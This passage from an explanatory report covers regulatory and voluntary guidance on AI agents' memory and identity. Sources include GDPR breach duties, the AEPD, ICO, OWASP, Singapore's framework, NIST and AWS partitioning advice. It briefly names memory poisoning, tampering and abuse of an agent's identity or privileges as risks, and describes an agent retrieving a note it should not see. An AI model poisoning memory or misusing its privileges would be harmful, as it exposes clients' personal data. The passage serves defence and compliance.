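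The same roles determine who must report a failure. If Ben's assistant retrieves the note about the finance director, the firm may have had a personal data breach. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. With a log of reads, the firm could find out within the 72 hours who had received the note.

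### Which guidance is binding

Regulators can impose fines for breaking the GDPR. The AEPD, which enforces that law in Spain, explains in its guidance how it thinks the GDPR applies to agents, though the guidance isn't a separate law. The ICO's report is more tentative. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), it identifies possible problems without setting out detailed measures to deal with them.

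The other main guidance is voluntary. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists memory poisoning and the abuse of identity and privileges among the ten main risks for agentic applications. Lin and colleagues also describe OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, software that checks memories for tampering, enforces policies and can restore earlier versions. Singapore's model framework for agentic AI recommends limiting what agents can access from the start and making named people accountable for them. The US standards institute NIST has begun work on how existing methods of identifying and authorising users could apply to agents.

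| Source | Main advice on memory or identity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AEPD | Separate memory by purpose, and where appropriate by case and user | A regulator's guidance on binding law |
| ICO | Limit agents' data and purposes, and settle who is responsible | A regulator's early views on binding law |
| OWASP | Guard against poisoned memory and misuse of an agent's identity | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | Limit agents' access and keep people accountable | Voluntary |
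| NIST | Develop ways to identify agents and control their authority | Voluntary, and still at an early stage |
| AWS | Partition memory, give each agent its own role, and name shared areas explicitly | A supplier's advice |

A contract can make voluntary advice binding. Orchard could require the firm to follow AWS's advice on separate roles, and sue if it didn't. Ignoring well-known guidance might also make it harder for the firm to persuade a regulator that its security was adequate.

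The AEPD also describes a "rule of 2", under which an agent that works without human supervision should have no more than two of these three: input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive information, and the power to act. The website agent already takes messages from strangers and books appointments. Giving it read access to client notes would add the third, and that change alone could make it unsafe.

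AWS and the AEPD draw the boundaries differently. AWS suggests dividing memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, labels that software can easily check. The AEPD starts from the purpose of the work. If the firm ran both Orchard's payroll and a marketing campaign for it, a partition by customer would let the marketing agent read what the payroll agent had stored about Orchard's staff. To divide memory by purpose, the firm would need a separate store for each job.
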